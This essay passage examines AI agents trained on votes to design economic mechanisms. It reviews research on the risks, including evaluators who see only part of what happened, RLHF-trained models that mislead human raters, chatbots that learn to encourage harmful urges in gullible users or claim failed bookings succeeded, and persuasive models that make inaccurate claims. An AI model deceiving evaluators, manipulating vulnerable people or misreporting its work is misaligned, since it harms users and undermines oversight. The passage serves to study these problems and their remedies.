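Four players depend on a common pool of 200 coins. Each round, the mechanism distributes coins to the players, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Returned coins grow by 40%, but the pool can never hold more than 200. If the mechanism hands out the full pool and players keep 29% of it, the pool refills completely, so the group can take about 57 coins a round indefinitely. If they all keep everything, they get 200 coins once and the game ends.

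The agent was not vote-trained. Its reward was the total number of coins the players kept over 40 rounds, which the study calls the surplus. Koster and colleagues trained it on virtual players that imitated people from 537 earlier games. They then compared it with three simple rules, using 40 groups of new players for each:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient |
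|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional to coins last returned | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Trained agent | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares let players free-ride until the pool was empty, so the low inequality in the first two rows mostly means that everybody got little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next and could never rejoin. The agent produced a surplus about 150% larger than the next largest, which came from the proportional rule. It kept all four players active only slightly more often than the mixed rule did.

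The agent shared the pool more equally when it was full and became stricter when it was low. It also shut out players who had returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

The agent's policy was still hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that copied its main idea. The rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares depends on the number of coins in the pool, $R$:

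$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

The researchers chose the exponent by testing many values on virtual players. With 200 coins in the pool, everyone gets an equal share. With 190 coins, equal shares have about a third of the weight. With 180 coins they have about a tenth, and with 150 almost none.

When new groups played under each mechanism, the simple rule and the agent produced similar surpluses, and the simple rule divided the coins more equally. The researchers then retrained the agent on data from 990 games and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. The retrained agent produced a larger surplus than the simple rule, but the simple rule again divided the coins more equally.

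Players clearly preferred the simple rule to the mechanism that made the group richest. They rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were keener to play under it again.

The experiment can't show that people like rules they understand, because there are two other possible explanations for the result. Players under the simple rule also had more equal earnings, and they may have valued that equality for its own sake. The researchers also explained the simple rule to its players, but told the agent's players only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. They made that message less informative on purpose. Giving a third set of players the simple rule with the vague message would show how much the explanation mattered.

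Players may also have had good reason to see the agent as unfair. A supplementary figure in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained agents, unlike the simple rule, sometimes shut out players who had just returned a sizeable number of coins. This may have helped the pool in the long run, but it would look arbitrary to the player.

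The ratings are weaker evidence than a vote would be. Each player experienced one mechanism and rated it on a five-point scale, so nobody compared the two directly. If a vote had gone the same way, an agent trained on it would probably have moved towards the simple rule, which would have lowered the group's total earnings and divided them more equally. Whether that counts as a Goodhart effect depends on the measure of welfare.

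An explanation can make a mechanism popular without telling people enough to predict what it will do. The players who liked the simple rule also knew only its gist. Their instructions said that the manager would tend to give to everyone when there were "a lot of flowers in the field", where the flowers stood for coins in the pool. A player who saw the pool three-quarters full might reasonably have expected roughly equal shares, but the formula gives equality almost no weight at that point.

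People can learn to respond well to a mechanism without understanding it. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row under either the retrained agent or the proportional rule. Under the agent, the surplus grew from the first game to the third, although players still had only the vague message. Under the proportional rule, the surplus fell, even though the instructions explained that the group could sustain the pool if everyone kept 29%.

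*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) provides some further evidence that a simple copy of a learned policy can perform almost as well as the original. In its simulation, people shared many small, overlapping pools with their neighbours. In a network where a few people had far more neighbours than the rest, the trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Proportional sharing achieved about 50% cooperation and a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A simple rule based on how many neighbours each person had performed almost as well as the planner, and held up better when the researchers changed the network or the settings. The simulation had no human players, so it did not test popularity, but it suggests that a rule people can read need not perform much worse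 than a learned policy.

### What players could see in the Democratic AI game

In the Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues made the mechanisms easier to judge by letting people play under both for ten rounds before voting. Players learned about the vote before these rounds began, so they could pay attention to what they would need to know. The results screen listed everyone's earnings, so players could also see effects on others that might otherwise have been hidden. These effects would be much harder to show in a population of four million than in a group of four.

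Because the agent had no memory, the researchers could also draw HCRM as a surface for each set of endowments. The axes are the fraction of their coins that the head player contributes and the average fraction that the tail players contribute, and the colour at each point is the head player's share of the fund. An agent that remembered earlier rounds would have required a different surface for every possible history.

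The drawing averages over the three tail players, so it can't show what happens to one who contributes much less than the other two. It also helped the researchers more than the voters, who had to learn the rule from experience. A real government might value such a drawing too, since officials could use it to inspect a mechanism before putting it to a vote.

Tacchetti and colleagues argue that transparency gives social policies legitimacy, and that there may be a fundamental trade-off between how powerful a learned system is and how easily people can interpret it. The trade-off was mild in the common-pool game, where Koster and colleagues report that a version of their agent trained without memory performed similarly but slightly less well. The pool itself carries some information about the past, though, so memory might matter more elsewhere.

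After voting in the Democratic AI study, players picked which of their two referees was more transparent or predictable. They favoured HCRM over the mechanism trained on rational players. They also favoured it over an equal split ("perhaps incongruously", Koster and colleagues write), even though no rule is easier to describe than an equal split.

This odd result has several possible explanations. Players had just voted, mostly for HCRM, and may have credited their favourite with every good quality on the list. They may also have been thinking about their earnings rather than the rule. Under an equal split, a player's payout is 0.4 times the group's total contribution, so it depends as much on each of the other three players' contributions as on their own. HCRM ties the payout more closely to the player's own contribution. Finally, the game presented an equal split as the default, so the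 equal-split referee never appeared to do anything, which may have puzzled players.

Answers to this question are therefore poor evidence that people understood HCRM. A better test would be to show players a set of contributions and offer a small reward for predicting the payouts accurately.

### Rules that people can check for themselves

One way a rule can be easy to understand is that a person can see which strategy is best without working through everything that others might do. The economist Shengwu Li made this idea precise in a 2017 paper on "obviously strategy-proof" mechanisms. He called a strategy obviously dominant if, at the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best.

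The best strategy can be easier to see in one auction than in another. Suppose a lamp is worth 30 coins to you. In one auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. While the price is below 30, staying in can't leave you worse off than quitting, because you can always quit later. In the other, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding 30 is again your best strategy, but this is harder to see. A bid of 35 might win the lamp for almost nothing, while a bid of 30 might lose, so you have to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids the others might make.

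Li found that people make fewer mistakes when the best strategy is obvious. In one of his experiments, groups of four divided up four cash prizes in order of priority. When participants submitted ranked lists, about 36% of games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had played their best strategy, compared with about 7% when participants took turns choosing.

The rules in the Democratic AI game differ in the same way. Under the libertarian rule, a player with 10 coins who contributes everything gets 16 regardless of what the other players do, and any smaller contribution earns less, so contributing everything is obviously dominant.

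Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a tail player in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group again does best by contributing all 4 coins, whatever the others do, but this can leave the player with as little as 6.4 coins. Contributing only 2 can leave the player with 8.4 if the head player contributes everything and the other tail players nothing. Contributing all 4 would have earned 11.2 in that case, but a player can see this only by comparing the two choices case by case. Real tail players with 4 coins still learned to contribute quickly, so repeated play can make up for a rule that isn't obvious.

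Li's test is about how to act under a rule, but a voter could use a similar test to choose between rules. If the least you could get under a new mechanism is more than the most you could get under the old one, you can vote for the new one without risk to your own payoff, even if you understand nothing else about it. Few reforms would pass such a strict test, but a guarantee that comes close would make a complicated mechanism much easier to judge.

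### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers who train AI systems on human ratings face the same problem when the raters can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses it mathematically. Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that evaluators assign from what they can see. Evaluators overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

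$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Suppose training finds a policy with a higher apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower true value $J$ than the truly best policy. Then either $E^+$ must have risen or $E^-$ must have fallen. The paper calls a rise in $E^+$ deceptive inflation when the apparent value also rises, and a fall in $E^-$ overjustification when it comes at the expense of true value.

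For example, suppose the best policy pays each person 20 coins in cash and has no hidden costs or benefits. An agent could win votes from it by inflation, offering a policy that pays 24 coins in cash but adds an unnoticed debt of 6 coins per person. That policy appears to be worth 24 coins per person but is worth only 18.

Suppose the best policy also spends 6 coins per person on drains that nobody notices, so it is worth 26 coins to each person but appears to be worth 20. An agent could win votes by overjustification, which here means keeping the drains but taking 3 coins from each person's cash to advertise them. The new policy is worth 23 coins and appears to be worth 23, so it beats the best policy even though it leaves everyone 3 coins poorer.

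The advertising campaign deceives nobody, so a check for false beliefs alone would miss part of the harm from limited observation. The theorem shows which errors must occur if the most popular policy differs from the best one, but not how often the two policies differ or how large the loss is.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human-style approval to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and write computer programs. Human evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer. They approved more answers after the models were trained, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

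Some of the trained models' programs passed the simple tests that evaluators were likely to run but failed more thorough ones, and the programs also became harder to read. This suggests that training on approval can produce complexity. An agent rewarded for votes could learn to design confusing mechanisms if voters tend to approve mechanisms they find confusing. If voters tend to reject what they can't follow, as the common-pool ratings hint, the agent would learn to keep its rules simple.

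The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study judged answers under time pressure and were not affected by the results. They were more like people who vote on a policy from its description than like the players in Democratic AI.

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed in 2025 that developers correct for what evaluators can't see by modelling evaluators' beliefs about a system's behaviour and interpreting their ratings in that light. For a policy agent, this might mean treating a vote for policy B as a judgement on ten rounds of payments, not on the life of the fund. The method depends on an accurate model of those beliefs, which is difficult to build.

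In another 2025 paper, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues dealt with delay more directly. They simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice, such as what happens after a customer buys the product it recommends, and showed evaluators these consequences before asking for a rating. Chatbots trained on these ratings served users better than chatbots trained on immediate impressions.

Voters could likewise see a forecast before choosing between A and B. A forecast that ends at round 10 would still make B look better, while one that runs to round 30 would show B paying nothing for 19 rounds. Whoever sets the length of the forecast could therefore decide the vote.

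## Does an agent that argues for its own policy learn to mislead?

Voters might see messages before they choose, such as a forecast. An agent that only allocates coins has to win votes through what people receive, or what they notice of it. If it also writes the messages, it can win votes by changing what voters expect, without changing their payments.

In the five-person example, let $d_i$ again be person $i$'s gain as a fraction of their baseline payment of 20 coins, and let $m_i$ be the amount by which a message shifts their estimate of that gain. The probability of a favourable vote becomes

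$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(d_i+m_i)}}.$$

A message that adds 0.1 to a voter's estimate raises the reward as much as paying that voter 2 more coins. But the coins are limited, and sending a message takes almost no resources. Suppose the agent offers everyone 18 coins and the slope $s$ is 5. If voters know this, the offer gets 1.9 votes on average. If a message convinces them they will each get 22 coins, it gets 3.1.

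Neither referee in the Democratic AI study sent messages. Players had also seen both at work before they voted, so a false promise would probably have failed. Messages matter more when people vote on a policy they haven't tried. The candidates in the LLM Economist wrote platforms, but nobody trained them on the election results.

### Training a model on votes for its speeches

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models this way, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each model received a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a one-paragraph campaign speech, with instructions to stay faithful to the biography while being as compelling as possible.

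For each of 1,024 candidates, the model wrote two speeches, and 20 simulated voters chose between them. A third language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each voter as a different character. In the first training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the speech the majority preferred, which makes the model more likely to write similar speeches. In the second, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments on both speeches. They then tested the trained models against the untrained ones on 1,024 new candidates.

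| Model | Trained on | Win rate against untrained model | "Disinformation" | Populist language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | nothing | | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen | preferred speeches | 52.41% | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen | preferred speeches and comments | 53.04% | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama | nothing | | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama | preferred speeches | 54.16% | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama | preferred speeches and comments | 54.87% | 6.41% | 24.97% |

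A tie would be 50%, so training gained between 2.4 and 4.9 points. (The abstract of the paper sets Llama's largest gain in votes beside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, so its election figures don't describe any one model.)

The judge, another language model, counted a speech as disinformation only if it introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that the model writing it had not been given. A correct figure would therefore count if it was missing from that model's input, but an invented war record would not. For populism, the judge looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which need not be false. El and Zou checked 20 speeches by hand for each measure and agreed with the judge on 18.

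The increases in disinformation are also small, at 13 to 16 more speeches in every 1,024. If we treat the speeches as independent samples, each increase is less than 1.5 standard errors, so any one of them could easily be chance. Disinformation rose in all four comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any one increase alone, but the comparisons aren't fully independent because the two training methods share a baseline for each model.

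A second experiment makes me-too explanations harder to sustain.

Disinformation didn't rise on average when El and Zou changed the audience. This time they described each voter by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by more than before, with gains of 4.0 to 7.1 points, and populist language rose by 14% to 25% of its starting level. Disinformation fell by 12% for one of the four trained models and rose by 2% to 8% for the others. The models could evidently win votes without inventing more numbers, and the increase in populist language is the more robust finding.

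El and Zou also trained models to write social media posts that simulated users would like. With the second method, the share of Qwen's posts that added numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Both models' posts became more popular, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less accurate.

The simulated elections were a poor test of whether voters can resist false claims. Voters saw only the two speeches, so they couldn't check a number against the biography. Some of the characters came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The speeches also described candidates rather than payments, so the experiment can't show whether voters became more mistaken about what a policy would pay them.

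El and Zou tested their results on people only in a third task, writing product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that a model can learn to please a real audience by training on a simulated one, but it comes from 38 people and doesn't bear directly on elections.

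### Do simulated voters respond as people do?

Other comparisons between simulated and real people have had mixed results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a favourable one, in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 survey experiments. GPT-4's estimates of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were on average at least as good as human forecasts. The paper itself warns that researchers have a lot of freedom in how they set up such simulations.

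Effect sizes can also be wrong even when the correlation is high. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) simulated a real Facebook experiment on voter turnout. As in the original, social messages mobilised more people than purely informational ones, but the effect sizes differed. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) matched 176 simulated participants one to one with human participants and found that the language model overestimated how well its own attempts to debias news would work.

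Such an overestimate matters when one language model writes the speeches and another plays the voters. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text simply because it resembles the audience model's own style. The personas assigned to the simulated voters also matter. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to play partisans made their endorsements of political messages more polarised, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques.

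Simulated voters can probably become more realistic. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary simulated listeners scored 64.7 for how human they seemed, compared with 80.0 for real people. Simulated listeners with an explicit model of how their beliefs depended on one another scored 81.3, though a language model gave the scores.

Simulated voters used to train an agent need to be accurate on more than ordinary messages. Training favors messages that win simulated votes, so it can find ones on which the simulation is unusually wrong, just as a search through thousands of policies finds the few that voters misjudge. Researchers can detect these errors only by showing the resulting messages to people.

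### Persuasion and accuracy in conversations with people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

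One part of the study closely resembles vote training. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. For two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

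They also fine-tuned the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, much as El and Zou fine-tuned theirs on winning speeches. This raised the models' accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't clearly make them more persuasive. So imitating past winners doesn't always make a model less accurate. In this comparison, accuracy fell only under the method that made the models more persuasive.

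The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy was larger in other cases. Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. By these figures, models in the most persuasive conditions made over three times as many accurate claims per conversation as average, but about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

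The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If the inaccuracy is a by-product, requiring an agent to be accurate might lose it few votes, as long as it could still make many claims. But an agent rewarded only for votes has no reason to check its claims.

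El and Zou suggest that real people might penalise fabricated information where simulated ones don't, but a later study casts doubt on this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, over 18,978 conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

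The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap. But when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

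Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decay would limit an agent that had to keep its supporters for years, but an agent that writes to voters just before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote.

### Finding the people who are easiest to mislead

An agent that can write a different message to each voter may also learn whom to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training small language models on approval from simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement.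 Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the untrained model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

In another task, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A policy agent that could no longer make false claims might similarly learn to steer voters away from awkward questions.

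These users were all simulated, and later evidence from real people suggests that tailoring arguments to individuals adds little. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by less than one point under every method they tried. The effect could still be large for a small group of people, which can be enough to decide a close election.

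Private messages also let an agent make promises that can't all be true. Suppose it offers 21, 21, 21, 0 and 0 coins but tells each of the five people that they are among the three winners. All five may vote for the offer. If the messages were public, anyone could see that the promises added up to 105 coins and didn't match the payments.

### Informing or misleading?

Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Most participants in the Valencia experiment voted against a tax that would have left them better off, and an agent could have won some of them over by explaining how other players would respond. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue in their 2026 paper that AI persuasion could leave people better informed, depending on how accurate it is compared with the persuasion it replaces.

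*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same model can persuade people of both right and wrong answers. People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. For each question, a coin toss decided whether the persuader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would argue for the right answer or the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Those with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who also earned bonuses, moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

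A policy agent always argues for its own policy, so its messages will tend to inform voters when the policy is better than they think and mislead them when it is worse. Being able to persuade voters also weakens the agent's incentive to find a good policy, because it can win with a worse one.

People did become more resistant to false arguments. Their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers didn't clearly fall. Voters who deal with the same agent year after year might learn in the same way, if they can find out when it was wrong.

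To tell whether a message informs or misleads, researchers could check whether it makes voters' estimates of their own payoffs more accurate. Let $g_i$ be what person $i$ would really gain from the policy, $b_i$ their estimate before the message and $a_i$ their estimate afterwards. The average improvement is

$$\frac1n\sum_i \Big(|b_i-g_i| - |a_i-g_i|\Big).$$

It is positive if the message informs people and negative if it misleads them. The table shows three cases for a single voter, with values in coins.

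| True gain | Estimate before | Estimate after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | +2 | 3 |
| −2 | −1 | +4 | −5 |
| +3 | −1 | +9 | −2 |

In the last case, the message leads the voter to choose the policy that pays them more, but it exaggerates so much that their estimate gets worse, which a count of good votes would not show.

The test also catches messages that are true but selective. An agent could truthfully tell voters that Policy B pays 12 coins a round and leave out that the fund runs out in round 11. A fact-checker would pass the message, but voters' estimates of their total payments would probably get worse. Asking people whether they feel better informed can't replace the test, given how much they felt they had learned from inaccurate claims.

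Researchers would need a comparison group that gets no message, because people may revise their estimates without one. A small payment for accuracy would discourage careless answers. Researchers should also report results for different groups of voters, since an average could hide a few people whom the agent had badly misled. Some messages win votes without changing anyone's estimate of their own payoff, for example by appealing to fairness or blaming an enemy. For appeals to fairness, researchers could also ask people to estimate what others will receive.

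Researchers would have to repeat the test during training to find out whether an agent learns to mislead. If votes rise while the average improvement falls below zero, the agent is winning by making people more wrong about their own interests. Neither El and Zou's experiment nor Liu and colleagues' could show this. El and Zou trained models on votes but gave the voters no payoffs to estimate. Liu and colleagues had right answers to compare with but didn't train the persuader.

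## Which protections for minorities can be built in, and what do they cost?

The offer of 21, 21, 21, 0 and 0 coins wins even when everyone understands it, so accurate messages would not help the two people who get nothing. To protect them, researchers have to change what the agent is rewarded for, how people vote, or what the agent can do. The examples below again start from a baseline of 20 coins each.

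### A floor under everyone

A welfare floor is a rule that nobody may fall below a set level, whatever the vote. If person $i$ gets $b_i$ under the baseline and $w_i$ under the offer, an agent with a floor at 90% of the baseline solves

$$\text{maximise expected votes} \quad \text{subject to } w_i \ge 0.9\,b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Everyone now keeps at least 18 coins, so the most anyone can lose falls from 20 coins to 2. The group keeps at least 90 coins in total.

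The floor also makes it less rewarding to single someone out. When voters respond smoothly, the votes an agent gains by moving coins from one person to the other four grow roughly with the cube of the loss. A loss one-tenth as large should therefore earn about a thousandth as many votes. The exact figures depend on how sharply people respond:

| Slope | Votes gained by taking 20 coins | Votes gained by taking 2 coins | Ratio |
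|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.044 | 0.00005 | about 830 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.0024 | about 260 |
| 22 | 1.48 | 0.14 | about 11 |

The slope in the last row is close to that of the virtual voters in the Democratic AI study, so an agent trained on them would still have some incentive to push one person down to the floor. If people always vote for whichever mechanism pays them more, the floor limits that person's loss but doesn't reduce the agent's gain at all.

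The floor can also block good policies. Payments of 32, 32, 32, 32 and 17 add up to 145 coins, but the fifth person is one coin below the floor. If the agent can move coins freely, it can fix this by taking a quarter of a coin from each of the four gainers. If others can't make up the loss, as when someone loses a quiet street, the floor costs the group 45 coins to spare one person a loss only slightly bigger than the permitted one.

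A floor that moves with the baseline protects people less over time. If each winning offer becomes the next baseline, someone who starts with 20 coins can lose 10% at every election and have about 7 left after ten elections. A floor fixed at 18 coins prevents this.

Researchers could instead use a soft floor, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each coin someone is left below the floor. The agent will break the floor whenever the votes it gains outweigh the penalty. At a slope of 5, taking everything from one person wins about 0.61 more votes than stopping at the floor and leaves that person 18 coins short, so the agent gains by taking everything if the penalty is below about 0.034 votes per coin.

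A guaranteed minimum avoids that trade-off but is difficult to provide when earnings depend on behaviour. In the Democratic AI game, researchers could have guaranteed each player a minimum share of the fund, but not a minimum number of coins from it, because the players decide how big the fund is.

### Requiring more than a majority

A supermajority rule requires $q$ of $n$ votes. If everyone starts with the same number of coins and votes for whichever mechanism pays them more, a winning mechanism must leave at least $q$ people better off, but it can leave the group with little more than $q/n$ of its original total. In a group of five, a simple majority rule therefore protects about 60% of the coins, and a four-fifths rule protects about 80%.

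That protection shrinks when people start unequal. If one person has 60 coins and the other four have 10 each, the four can approve an offer that leaves the group with little more than 40 coins. It also covers only one election. If each winning offer becomes the next baseline, the coins can still disappear under a four-fifths rule:

| Payments to the five people | Total | Vote against the row above |
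|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | |
| 21, 21, 21, 21, 0 | 84 | wins 4–1 |
| 22, 22, 22, 0, 1 | 67 | wins 4–1 |
| 23, 23, 0, 1, 2 | 49 | wins 4–1 |
| 24, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 30 | wins 4–1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | wins 4–1 |

At the end all five would vote to go back to 20 coins each, which completes a cycle.

In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that if a policy needs 64% of the vote to replace another, at least one policy is unbeatable, however many issues are at stake. Their proof assumes that voters prefer policies close to their own ideal and that those ideals cluster towards the middle. It doesn't apply when people divide coins, and even an 80% rule fails there, because each person's ideal is to have all the coins and these ideals have no middle to cluster around.

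Only unanimity protects everyone from any loss. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why groups rarely require it. As a group requires more votes, each member faces less risk that others will impose a harmful decision, but agreement takes more time and bargaining. The best threshold minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement, and there is no general reason for it to be 50%.

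Under unanimity, the fifth person could veto a split of 32, 32, 32, 32 and 17 coins. They could also hold out for most of the gain, for example by refusing anything below 64 coins, which would leave the others with 20.25 each. An agent that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer could avoid this bargaining by proposing 29 coins for everyone, but every voter would still need to recognise the improvement. If each does so with 95% probability, five people all approve 77% of the time and a hundred people all approve less than 1% of the time. *Voting Squared: Quadratic Voting in Democratic Politics* (2015) lists supermajority rules among the remedies for majority tyranny that do not work as intended, for example because they create gridlock.

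Supermajority rules also protect whoever benefits from the baseline, whether or not they are vulnerable. In the Democratic AI elections, a 64% threshold would have let the trained mechanism replace the strict egalitarian mechanism, against which it won 66.2% of the votes, but not the libertarian one, against which it won 60.8%. The threshold would have protected a minority made up of the rich head players.

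A vote threshold changes what the agent learns only if the agent is rewarded for winning. An agent rewarded for each vote learns the same mechanism whether it needs three votes or five to win. In that case, the threshold can reject a bad mechanism but can't steer training towards a better one.

### Rewarding the agent for the worst off

A mixed objective adds a welfare measure to the votes. For example, the reward could be

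$$\text{expected votes} + \lambda \min_i \frac{w_i}{b_i},$$

where the second term is the payment of the person who does worst relative to the baseline, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

The right weight $\lambda$ depends on how sharply voters respond, measured here by a slope. When the agent can only redistribute coins, an equal split beats offers that shortchange a minority if $\lambda$ is above about 0.05 at a slope of 1.4, 0.62 at a slope of 5, and 2.9 at a slope of 22. A researcher who underestimates the slope will therefore protect the minority too weakly.

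A weight large enough to prevent exploitation can also make the agent reject worthwhile policies. Suppose the slope is 5, the weight is 0.62, and the agent must choose between giving four people 32 coins each and the fifth 17, or giving all five 25. It narrowly prefers the equal split, which raises the lowest payment by 8 coins but reduces the group's total by 20. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much one cares about the worst off relative to total earnings.

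Another option is to multiply people's payments together. Any offer that leaves someone with nothing then scores zero, so this rules out 21, 21, 21, 0 and 0. It permits 32, 32, 32, 32 and 17, whose product is more than five times that of the baseline. But it also permits someone to lose almost everything if others gain enough. For example, the fifth person's payment could fall to just over 3 coins if the other four got 32 each.

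The strictest version drops the average altogether, and researchers who train chatbots have tested it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to maximise the score of whichever group of raters it served worst, checking which group that was at each training step. To form the groups beforehand, they had to choose how many there would be and give each one a scoring model. They assigned each rater to the scoring model that best predicted that rater's choices, refitted each model to its own raters, and repeated both steps until the groups stopped changing.

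Ordinary training served minorities badly. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single scoring model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 70% when the groups were equal. After ordinary training on this data, the chatbot gave better answers by the minority's standards than the untrained model in about 45% of comparisons. Max-min training raised that to between 56% and 60%, and the majority did no worse.

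That comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have used equal groups for max-min training. Ordinary training on equal groups gave the second group a win rate of 52% to 54%, and max-min training improved on that by only 2 to 8 points. GPT-4 also both simulated the raters and judged the answers, with only 50 test prompts. And a chatbot can sometimes please both groups with the same answer, whereas two people can't both receive the same coin. In an earlier test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both.

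Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min training does worse when the worst-off group is small. The scoring model for a small group has little data to learn from, so training may maximise a poor estimate of what the group wants. In their version of the film-review test, the minority needed to make up about 20% of raters before it did about as well as the majority. They raised win rates by up to 20% by learning shared features from everyone's choices and using each group's own data only to decide how much each feature matters to that group.

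Max-min objectives also have a problem of scale. *MPO* (2025) points out that max-min training generalises training on a weighted sum of scores. In symbols,

$$\min_u r_u = \min_{\lambda} \sum_u \lambda_u r_u,$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s score and the weights $\lambda_u$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The minimum puts all the weight on the lowest score, so it matters a great deal which group that is. But choices reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in one group's model leaves all its predicted choices unchanged, yet that group may never again count as the worst off. A policy agent that pays people in coins can avoid this problem by comparing coins, provided that a coin is worth about the same to everyone.

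*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that developers should protect minorities when they construct the objective, because later corrections treat only the symptoms. Its evidence comes from controlled data with fixed groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that max-min and similar methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but notes that some of the work connecting them to voting theory is still in preprint.

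### Votes that carry intensity

Instead of changing the agent's reward, researchers can give people ballots that record how much they care. Under quadratic voting, a person can cast as many votes as they can pay for, but $v$ votes cost an amount proportional to $v^2$. Suppose every extra vote has the same small chance $p$ of deciding the result, and $v$ votes cost $cv^2$. A voter who would gain $g$ coins chooses $v$ to maximise

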